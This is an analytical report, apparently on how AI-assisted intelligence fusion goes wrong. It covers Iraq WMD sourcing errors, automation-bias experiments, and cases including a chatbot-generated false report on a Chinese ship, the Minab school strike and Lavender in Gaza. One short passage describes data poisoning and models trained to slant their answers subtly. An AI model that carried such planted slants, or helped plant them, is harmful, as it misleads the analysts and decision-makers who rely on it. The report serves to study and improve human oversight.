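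### Deception and poisoned data

Everyone in the chain can do their work properly and still pass on a lie. A crew may broadcast a false position, an army may put out decoys, or somebody may forge a document. Fusion helps if the deceiver can fool only one type of sensor, but it makes the deception more convincing if the deceiver can supply several consistent signs.

The claim that Iraq had agreed to buy uranium from Niger rested mainly on three reports from a foreign intelligence service. The CIA later concluded that they were based on forged documents and recalled all three, so what had looked like a series of reports came from one set of forgeries. Inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency recognised the fakes immediately. One document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. But according to *Case Study*, the CIA had access to the documents from October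 2002 and took months to examine them properly.

Fear of deception can also mislead analysts. When Iraq said that the aluminium tubes were for rockets, some analysts called this a cover story and counted it as support for the centrifuge theory. But Iraq had reason to say this whether or not it was true, so the statement had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should have barely changed their assessment. Analysts also suggested that the wall in the satellite images might be a temporary structure meant to fool them, but the same reasoning could dismiss any image that contradicted Curveball.

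In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, or the documents it retrieves, so that it gives wrong answers. A decoy misleads the system about one place, but poisoned training data can affect every case of a certain kind. The images and reports the analyst sees may all be authentic, so checking an answer against its sources may miss the problem. The Cipher Brief's contributor, who works for a company with an AI-based product, worries about models whose makers have trained them to slant their answers subtly in a chosen direction. The article gives no example of this happening in an intelligence service.

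### Why the user cannot see the error

Most of these mistakes are hard to see because the product no longer shows where its information came from. In autumn 2002, a foreign official told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator. The chief passed the warning on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed that other sources supported the case and could not imagine that Curveball was "it". A list of sources with the number of reports from each would have shown him how much of the case depended on Curveball.

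Doubts can also disappear when one judgement becomes the basis of another. The Senate Intelligence Committee's July 2004 report, as summarised by the Acronym Institute, found a "layering" effect in the Iraq estimate, which in a few significant cases built on earlier judgements without carrying their uncertainties forward. The same can happen when one automated model uses another's output as its input. Hughes and colleagues warn that errors can accumulate or interact unpredictably along such a chain.

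A single confidence figure can hide where the doubt comes from. Suppose a screen shows a ship's name with "95%" beside it. That may be only the classifier's score for the type of ship. The name is right only if the software also matched the radar detection to the correct vessel, say with 80 percent probability, and the registry entry is current, with 85 percent probability. If all three are independent, the whole label has about a 65 percent chance of being right. Even if the screen showed 65 percent, the analyst would not know whether to order another image or check the registry.

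Wording can also hide the difference between a plausible report and a reliable source. The October 2002 estimate described Curveball as a defector "deemed credible". The commission found that the phrase was apparently meant only to say that his reports were technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have taken it to mean that he was reliable.

A familiar format makes an error look like finished work. The same CIA memorandum listed the "detailed, technical nature" of Curveball's reporting among the reasons to believe him. Detail was weak evidence even then, since a fabricator could learn technical facts from public sources. It is weaker now that language models can produce a detailed, well-organised assessment whether or not the facts support it.

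Agreement between models can be misleading too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions with known answers. Each pair of models had errors with a correlation of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together perfectly. Some of this correlation would occur even between unrelated models, because their forecasts are compared with the same outcomes. For example, if two forecasters always said 50 percent, their errors would match exactly.

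*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids that difficulty by checking whether two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. They often did. Two related Llama models agreed on 97 percent of such questions. Models from the same developer, or with the same basic design, tended to agree more, and so did more accurate models. Replacing two mediocre models with two good ones may therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to catch by comparing the models' answers.

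Suppose two models each get 10 percent of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1 percent of questions, and when they agree, they are wrong about 1 time in 80. If they share most of their errors and are both wrong on 8 percent of questions, they are wrong about 1 time in 12 when they agree, which is barely better than the first model's error rate of 1 in 10.

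The British officials whom Hughes and colleagues studied were more willing to trust AI-based findings when intelligence from other, more easily explained sources supported them. This is a good test if the model hasn't already used that intelligence. An intercepted message that was among the model's inputs would seem to confirm the model's conclusion but would add no new evidence.

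## What experiments show about analysts' reliance on machine output

An analyst can stop an error in a fused product by checking it or refusing to believe it. Researchers have tested how often people do this with machine output, first in aviation and later in medicine, bail decisions and military work, according to *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*. Few of the experiments involve intelligence analysts, so most of the evidence comes from pilots, doctors, students and members of the public.

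### How researchers measure reliance

In many experiments, participants judge a case alone, see the machine's advice, and then keep or change their answer. Because the researchers know the correct answer and control when the advice is wrong, they can count how often people give up a right answer for wrong advice, which is a commission error, and how often they reject right advice, which may be a sign of algorithm aversion.

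A hypothetical analyst sorts 100 vehicles into launchers and trucks. Working alone, she is right 75 percent of the time. The software's advice is right for 60 vehicles and wrong for 40.

| Invented results | Advice right (60 vehicles) | Advice wrong (40 vehicles) |
|---|---|---|
| Her first answer already matched the advice | 45 | 10 |
| She disagreed, then switched | 9 | 6 |
| She disagreed and kept her answer | 6 | 24 |

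She switched to wrong advice six times, which is 6 percent of all the vehicles, 15 percent of those with wrong advice, and 20 percent of the 30 cases in which wrong advice contradicted her right answer. A reader who sees only a percentage can't tell how often she switched. Her refusals of right advice are even easier to miscount. She rejected 6 of the 15 corrections she was offered, or 40 percent. If researchers instead count every case in which the advice was right and she did not switch, they get 51 out of 60, or 85 percent, but in 45 of those cases her answer was already right.

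Some studies measure only the final answer. *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines over-reliance as the share of wrong-advice cases in which the person's decision matches the machine's. The analyst scores 40 percent by that measure because it counts ten mistakes she had already made on her own.

To detect omission errors, an experiment must include cases in which the machine should raise an alert but does not. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports such an experiment, using software that warns of unsafe prescriptions. Participants overlooked prescribing errors that the software failed to flag and acted on false alerts. Correct alerts, however, greatly reduced prescribing errors.

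### Why people accept wrong output

One explanation for automation bias is that people tend to avoid mental work. Romeo and Conti (2025) make this connection in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. The temptation to skip checks grows as the machine becomes more accurate. If checking an identification takes five minutes and the software is wrong once in ten times, an analyst finds an error for every 50 minutes of checking, on average. If it is wrong once in 500 times, she must check for nearly 42 hours to find one. Unless a single error could get somebody killed, skipping those checks may be a sensible use of her time.

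Divided attention is another proposed cause. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review, found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. But divided attention doesn't explain every case, because *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) found the bias in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis whose result was hard to verify. In the prescribing experiment, neither interruptions nor more complex tasks increased the errors. An analyst with no competing tasks may still accept a bad match if checking it means tracing four databases.

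*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* suggests that one reason clinicians stop looking for further evidence may also be that they feel the decision now belongs to the machine. It notes reports that the effect is strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. If the same holds for intelligence, it is especially worrying in warning work, where the usual message is that nothing has changed. The article adds that people are least likely to catch errors at the end of a shift, when they have several tasks in hand and the system has generally been reliable.

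*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that an organisation's protocols, doctrine and training can embed automation bias.

Romeo and Conti also describe how confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, can affect reliance on AI. People who are confident in their own judgement but know little about AI may rely too much on a model that agrees with them and too little on one that could correct them. For example, an analyst who already suspects that a cargo vessel is supplying a navy may too readily accept output that supports her suspicion and give too little weight to output that contradicts it.

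Lyell and Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with automation that was constantly highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, take this to mean that higher accuracy makes the bias more likely. The comparison does not fully support that conclusion, because the two kinds of automation differed in consistency as well as accuracy. Operators may simply keep monitoring a system after they have seen it perform badly.

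The finding also does not mean that an agency should prefer worse software. Suppose one system errs in 2 cases out of 100 and its users catch a quarter of the errors, while another errs in 20 and its users catch three-quarters. Users of the better system still miss fewer errors, 1.5 per 100 cases against 5. But each of its errors is three times as likely to reach the reader, who has little reason to expect it.

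Lyell and Coiera also found that few studies had tested whether people made significantly more errors with automation than a control group did without it. Without a control group, researchers may blame automation for errors that people would have made anyway.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) report the largest of the military-themed experiments in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in China and Russia, where they included only city dwellers.

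Each participant used a short guide to aircraft features to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. Participants completed five practice rounds with feedback and then ten real ones, which had a limit of seven or ten seconds and showed aircraft with parts hidden. In most of the real rounds, after giving an answer, they received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. Some recommendations came with a note that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and others with a note that it was still being tested and trained. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

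Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall in between. The table shows their estimates of how often people changed their answer after advice from the AI.

| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (had heard or read about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
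| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming and use of AI products) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The curve has the predicted shape but is shallow. Across experience levels, beginners and the group most inclined to switch differ by only five percentage points. The estimates for the highest level of knowledge rest on only 25 participants, who answered both quiz questions fully correctly.

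A more serious problem is that the table counts every change of answer, so someone who corrected a mistake counts the same as someone who followed advice into one. The curve therefore measures willingness to be persuaded by AI, and calling its peak automation bias requires further evidence. Horowitz and Kahn offer some. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of consequential switches that went from a wrong answer to a right one rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased.

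Many participants also had good reason to take advice. They got an average of 2.65 out of 5 practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two options, and someone who is guessing ought to listen to an adviser said to be extensively tested. The advice was right only about half the time, no better than guessing, but participants had little chance to discover this. Those with a perfect practice score changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got every practice round wrong.

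Comparing the AI with human advisers helps show whether participants were deferring to machines or just taking advice. Participants switched more often on the human's advice than on the AI's when the adviser was supposedly well tested, but more often on the AI's when the adviser was still in training. So the experiment does not show a general preference for machines over people.

### Cadets at West Point

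In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to future US Army officers, cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They invited 529 cadets taking a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier public survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

The test for automation bias used only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could work out the answer from the picture. Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 percent), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9 percent). The totals of 516 and 1,592 are about what one would expect for all the easier rounds with AI advice, including the half in which the advice was right and could not mislead anyone. The percentages therefore understate the bias.

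The paper's statistical model includes only the trials with wrong advice and adjusts for practice scores, background in AI, trust in AI, age and sex. Cadets followed the wrong advice in an estimated 8.3 percent of these trials (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1 percent), and the public did so in an estimated 18.2 percent (15.0 to 21.3 percent). On this task, cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice, and the confidence intervals do not overlap.

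Cadets also responded more than the public did to what they heard about the adviser. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 percent when it was not. The public switched at almost the same rate in both cases, 11.7 and 11.4 percent. The paper's summary tables give higher overall switching rates for both groups, so the contrast between the groups is more reliable than the exact rates. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made no significant difference to the cadets.

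Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the cadets' caution, though they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Their own model gives little support to the AI part of that explanation, because neither background in AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice once the model accounted for which group a person belonged to. Something else about cadets could be responsible, such as practice at making decisions under pressure or the kind of student who applies to West Point.

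The comparison has other weaknesses. More than half of the invited cadets did not complete the survey, and those who did earned a small course bonus. The public answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets answered three years later. The cadets were 72 percent male and all studied at one American academy, whereas the public sample was 43 percent male and came from nine countries. The most important weakness is that identifying a hypothetical aircraft in ten seconds, as a cadet did, is very different from spending a morning on a report, as an analyst does. Participants also faced no consequences for mistakes and had no supervisor waiting for the answer.

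### Refusing good advice

People can also make avoidable mistakes by overruling a machine that predicts better than they do, even if doing so feels like good judgement. Paul Meehl showed in 1954 that simple statistical formulas consistently predicted better than experts in a variety of settings (Hood, 2023, *The Devil You Don't Know*).

Failures seem to damage trust more than successes build it. Romeo and Conti note that the first failure can be especially harmful, and Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people distrusted a normally reliable system after seeing it fail. Self-confidence also affects reliance. Horowitz and Kahn describe work by Chong and colleagues (2022) in which confident people unfairly rejected a machine's input, while others blamed themselves for the machine's mistakes and kept relying on it even though it performed badly.

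The West Point study probably overstates how often people refuse good advice, which it makes look far more common than accepting bad advice. It reports algorithm aversion in 44.4 percent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 percent of the public's. The advice was right in only about half the trials, so these figures would mean that cadets turned down nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. The count more likely includes many rounds in which the participant's first answer already matched the advice, like the 45 vehicles that the imaginary analyst had no reason to relabel. Cadets had got 77 percent of their practice rounds right, so there would have been many such matches.

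If so, the 44 percent figure is almost useless for measuring distrust of algorithms. Kahn and colleagues call it a proxy that cannot separate active distrust from confidence in one's first answer. The two groups' nearly equal results are also weak evidence, because the cadets were probably right more often to begin with. To settle the matter, the researchers would need to report results from only the rounds in which correct advice contradicted a wrong first answer.

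### Working imagery analysts

During a fellowship at National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, NGA researcher Hood recruited 75 analysts with a background in GEOINT, of whom 47 finished the experiment. On average they had eight years' experience with imagery. They had to count the four-door sedans in four blurry satellite pictures, some of which also showed similar-looking two-door cars and hatchbacks.

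For each picture, Hood gave participants a suggested count that she attributed to an "AI agent" but had generated at random around the correct count, which two GEOINT analysts had settled beforehand. Half the participants saw only the suggested number. The others saw a dense table of statistics for six models, with instructions to find the best-fitting model from its scores and read off its count. Hood called the table the more explainable version, though many people would find it harder to understand.

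Analysts who saw the table counted more accurately, with an average error of 3.9 cars compared with 6.1 for those who saw a single number. Their answers were not significantly closer to the AI's suggestions, so the explanation does not seem to have helped by persuading them to make better use of those suggestions. They also did not spend significantly longer on the task. The table may have made them look more carefully at the picture, but the experiment did not measure that directly.

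Hood then compared what the analysts said about their reliance with what they did. Those who saw a single number reported relying on the AI more than the others did (3.72 points to 3.35), a difference that just missed statistical significance. Their actual counts showed no significant difference in reliance, though with only 47 people the experiment could have missed a modest one. Even so, the result gives managers a reason to doubt surveys in which analysts assess their own dependence on software. An analyst may honestly report treating the machine's output as only a suggestion without knowing how far it has shifted her answer.

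A follow-up experiment recruited 124 current and former NGA business analysts and editors, who counted the errors in short texts. The table was again associated with fewer mistakes and lower reported reliance, but not with a difference in actual reliance. The monograph prints the same averages for mistakes as for reported reliance, so at least one pair of averages must be a misprint, and only the direction of the result is usable.

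This time Hood let half the participants choose between the number and the table. About two-thirds of the choosers took the number, and they did as well as people assigned the table. Having a choice also kept more people working to the end, with 55 of 62 finishing, compared with 28 of the 62 who had no choice. This difference makes the accuracy comparison less reliable, because the people who finished without a choice may have differed from those who gave up.

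Neither experiment had a group without AI advice, so Hood's results cannot show whether the AI made analysts better or worse. They also leave out how often analysts changed a correct count to a wrong one. The main finding is that the form of the output can change accuracy while leaving measured reliance much the same.

Hood also tested how the presentation of advice affected 260 online workers, who played film executives deciding which films to produce from their posters. The software gave its advice either in words, such as "likely", or as a percentage. People whom Hood had led to think of themselves as non-experts accepted more recommendations when the format changed between practice and the real task, although an unexplained change might be expected to make them suspicious. The difference fell short of the usual significance threshold in the first of the two experiments but reappeared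 in the second. Because the posters had no right answers, the result shows that the format influenced people's choices, but not whether it made those choices worse. It is still a reason to test any change of format before analysts use it.

### Does professional experience protect people?

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

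| Radiologists | Ratings correct when the AI was right | Ratings correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced group rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between the columns combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the benefit of correct ones, which presumably raised the left-hand figures. To measure the harm alone, one would need to know how the same radiologists rated the same images with no suggestion.

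Experience in a profession is also different from experience with AI. The radiologists had trained to read the images themselves, which gave them an independent basis for disagreeing with the machine. Horowitz and Kahn measured whether people had heard of AI, used it or written programs, none of which teaches a person to recognise an aircraft. A general AI course is therefore unlikely to give an agency's staff the benefit that the senior radiologists got from years of reading mammograms.

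### Explanations and warnings

Romeo and Conti found that explanations, which designers often hope will help people catch more of a machine's errors, can make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to improve their decisions or reduce automation bias. An explanation may be so technical that it impresses people who cannot follow it, or so simple that it reassures them without giving them anything to check. Less experienced professionals who know little about AI appear to be the most vulnerable.

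*From Text to Trust* tested whether written analysis from a language model helped people who were already receiving an AI model's recommendation. The analysis made no significant difference to their accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance, whether they saw its parts together or one after another.

General warnings may not protect analysts from specific AI errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which people were warned in advance that AI was an unreliable source. Their overall trust in AI fell, but specific false statements from an AI influenced their reasoning as much as before. An analyst could therefore accept a banner's warning that AI makes mistakes and still repeat a false statement that appears below it.

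The evidence for checking is better, although it is hard to get people to do it. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI-based selection of job candidates, Kupfer and colleagues found that how intensively people verified the system's output affected the quality of their decisions. Romeo and Conti likewise conclude that more effort to verify output reduces complacency. But according to the prescribing study, the interventions tested up to then, including those focused on verification, had little success. These findings are compatible, because people who check more may catch more errors even though telling people to check changes little if checking is slow or they think it pointless.

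### How far the results apply to fused intelligence

Intelligence analysts almost certainly share the tendency to follow wrong machine advice. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review of 74 papers, describes it as a "fairly robust and generic effect across research fields". Later studies found it among cadets and radiologists, and no result described here suggests that intelligence training would remove it.

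The size of the effect in one setting cannot be assumed to hold in another. Cadets followed wrong advice about 8 percent of the time, while inexperienced radiologists gave wrong ratings about 80 percent of the time when the AI was wrong. These figures measure different things, and the conditions were very different. The cadets committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas the radiologists saw the AI's suggestion while they made their rating, after ten correct suggestions in a row. Analysts who open a fused product are closer to the radiologists in that the ship on the map usually has a name before they form their own view.

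Fused intelligence is also harder to check than most of the experimental tasks. In a 1992 flight-simulator experiment, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. The cockpit instruments contradicted the advice, but three-quarters of the pilots shut that engine down, compared with a quarter of pilots using a traditional checklist. By contrast, an analyst who has only a symbol and a name may have no contradictory evidence in view, and Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that difficult verification makes the bias worse. However, analysts often have more than ten seconds, and they can ask a colleague or request another image.

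Advice was also wrong more often in these experiments than it is likely to be in real use. It was wrong about half the time in the aircraft task and for 12 of the last 40 mammograms, and an agency would probably abandon a fusion system that failed so often. When errors are rarer, users have less practice at spotting them and more reason to expect the next answer to be right, so these experiments may underestimate how easily an occasional error gets through.

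*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that fluent and persuasive text from language models may increase over-reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls a similar concern plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. A randomised study described in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* found significant automation bias among physicians who used an advanced language model for diagnosis, but this does not show that prose misleads people more than a number or a map symbol would. To test that, researchers would have to give working analysts the same wrong identification in each form, with the same source records available, and count how many checked the records.

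## Known failures and near misses

Experiments on reliance usually test one person with one piece of advice. In a real operation, an error can pass through databases, software and several people before anyone acts on it. The public record is detailed enough to trace this in six cases: a false report about a Chinese ship, a missile strike on an Iranian school, Israel's targeting database Lavender, a strike near the Syrian village of Barisha, and two air-defence failures in 1988 and 2003. These cases cannot show how often fusion fails, because they became public only after people died or insiders spoke to journalists.

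### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated in the US military falsely warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed the incident on 18 September in a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, based on four unnamed sources.

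Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public material with intercepted signals from government databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

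CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. If it searched classified databases itself, it probably ran on a government network, because public chatbots can't access them. The underlying model could still have been commercial. According to Hindustan Times, a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

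Public accounts do not explain how the chatbot got the cargo wrong. It may have invented a detail or misread a real one. Many goods that could go into a nuclear programme also have other uses, so a suspicious entry on a manifest is weak evidence by itself. Iraq's aluminium tubes, for example, could be used in rockets. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries nuclear components, and a chatbot flags 95 percent of those ships but also 1 percent of the others. It would flag about 101 of every 10,000 ships, and only about one of those would be carrying the components.

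No retelling mentions anyone checking the conclusion before the report went out. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were in the air when officials called off the operation.

The retellings differ on what stopped the operation. According to Ynetnews, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered both the use of AI and the error. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that officials called off the operation after determining that the chatbot had misidentified the material. In Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, the turning point comes when officials find out that the report was AI-generated. Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that CNN's account does not explain the discovery.

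Why officials stopped the operation matters for preventing a repeat. They may have gone back to the manifest and the intercepts, in which case checking the sources stopped it. But if they stopped because they learned that AI had produced the report, the same false claim typed by a person might have gone through.

Nobody has said publicly what the ship was carrying. The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from one source, and a boarding would not necessarily have led to fighting. Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias, but it is unclear how far that bias was to blame, because the public accounts don't cover what the analyst checked or how much time was available. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their data long before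 AI. In her view, AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about where the data came from.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, reports that they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. An earlier Bloomberg article in the same newspaper, *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), put the toll at nearly 200 people, including an estimated 120 children. Both articles rely heavily on unnamed officials and others familiar with an internal Pentagon investigation.

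The error began with an old US intelligence record that classified the school's site as a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The land had once been part of a military compound, but commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the official database for developing targets. Other staff reviewed the building several times in the following years, but none updated MIDB.

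MIDB dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual entry. Its planned replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described MIDB as having "long-standing deficiencies". Yet the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, still treats MIDB as the authoritative source and makes it the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists. A school recorded there as a naval facility would presumably have passed a check against the no-strike list, because the check relied on the same incorrect record as the target.

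The Maven Smart System held the site under its old classification and recommended it as a target for the first day. Staff had previously needed hours to prepare target lists and assess how each target fitted the operation's objectives. With Maven, US Central Command (Centcom) did much of that work in several minutes.

The length of the list added to the risk. If one target record in 500 describes a site that has since become civilian, a list of 1,000 targets has about an 86 percent chance of including at least one such site, compared with 18 percent for a list of 100.

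#### What Maven contributed

Journalists and officials disagree about Maven's role. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, the available reporting does not establish that AI independently decided to attack the school in Minab. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Centcom, says people made the final decisions about what to attack and when.

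Officials involved in the Pentagon investigation told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault.

Both accounts could be true. Maven may have worked as Palantir designed it while its users relied on it for a check it did not perform. The evidence so far fits a sequence in which people misclassified the site, Maven helped move it onto a list of recommended targets, and people approved the strike. Investigators would have to publish Maven's logs to show whether the software made the old classification look more reliable.

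#### The checks that failed

Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders usually review targets before a strike. A commander may also order target vetting, an optional review of the intelligence and any new imagery. One former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping vetting for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but according to The Decoder, it remains unclear whether Centcom also vetted them.

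Specialists in civilian harm did not review the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian-protection units, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Officials also chose not to involve the team in planning. Its review had become routine in recent years but was not mandatory. The officials could not say whether the team would have caught the error, but its job included mapping the civilians around a target.

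Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, blamed neglect of the targeting profession as well as the databases. He told the reporters that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting declined as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that he had trouble finding people to do the work as early as 2017. The school's painted walls were visible in satellite images, but interpreting the images required someone with training and time.

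#### Official findings and later changes

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the Minab school strike. President Trump suggested that Iran was to blame, but weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

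In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The mission's report, which went to the UN Human Rights Council, is not binding. The White House dismissed the council as having accomplished nothing for human rights.

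The Pentagon's investigators submitted their report in April, but the department did not release it. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that officials intended to wait until after the elections at the earliest. A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. Without the report, the public has only selected findings from anonymous sources.

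Centcom has nevertheless tightened its targeting process and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, a Russian summary of Bloomberg's September report, lists dozens of adjustments to Maven, new public data on where civilians are, and extra checks on what a building is used for. Some defence officials and experts still privately think a repeat is likely.

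Palantir also built a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many it had missed. Its value depends on which records it uses. A check that relied only on MIDB would have identified the site as a naval facility again, whereas one that compared the record with recent images or public maps might have found the school.

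### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, working with the Hebrew site Local Call, published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. They said it combined surveillance data on people in Gaza and rated how likely each person was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They also said that at one point early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

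The officers said that people often approved its output with very little scrutiny. One described spending about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Keating summarises the magazine's findings by saying that personnel acted as a "rubber stamp" for a system that erred as much as 10 percent of the time. According to +972, that figure came from a manual check of a sample of several hundred people.

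In some of the reported errors, the software wrongly associated people with militants. A civilian could have the same name and nickname as a militant, or use a phone that had once belonged to one. The software could also mistake police officers and civil defence workers for fighters because they communicated in similar ways. Checking only whether the target was a man would catch few of these errors.

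At the reported rates, a list of 1,000 people would contain about 100 errors, and an officer could go through it in under six hours at 20 seconds a name. The 10 percent figure covers only Lavender's errors in identifying people, not mistakes about where they were or who was with them when a bomb fell.

In a 2024 statement to The Guardian, the Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, rather than a list of people it could attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

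Both descriptions can be true, because a database that cross-references sources can become a target list in practice if officers treat its entries as decisions. The dispute is over how officers used Lavender, particularly whether they carried out the independent examinations that the rules required. Interviews with six people can reveal a practice but not how common it was, and a statement of the rules cannot show whether officers followed them. To settle this, the military would have to release records of what analysts opened, how long they spent and how often they rejected a name.

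If the officers are right, commanders knew about the 10 percent error rate before the strikes and accepted it because they wanted many targets quickly. According to +972, commanders also permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a single junior militant, a claim about policy rather than software. The military says it assesses the expected civilian harm of each strike individually.

### The vehicle near Barisha

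In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha in northwestern Syria. About 300 metres away, a man named Barakat was going home from work at an olive press with two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. A US attack on their vehicle killed both friends, and Barakat lost his right arm.

Shabibi reports that most of the surveillance aircraft and sensors were pointed at the compound, and that Maven's computer vision detected the vehicle after people had missed it. The ground commander then called in the attack. Maven's role became public in 2026, about seven years later.

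On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle. The dispute is over whether the vehicle was a threat, and Shabibi's account does not suggest that Maven made that judgement. A detection can still influence the judgement by drawing a commander's attention to one object in the middle of a raid. Improving the software's ability to find vehicles would not help the commander tell farm workers from fighters.

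The survivor's account brought the strike to public attention. The military rejected Barakat's claim that the strike had harmed civilians. After an investigation by the US broadcaster NPR, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. Public evidence therefore does not show what Maven displayed, what else the commander knew, or whether the attack would have happened without the detection.

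### The Patriot shootdowns

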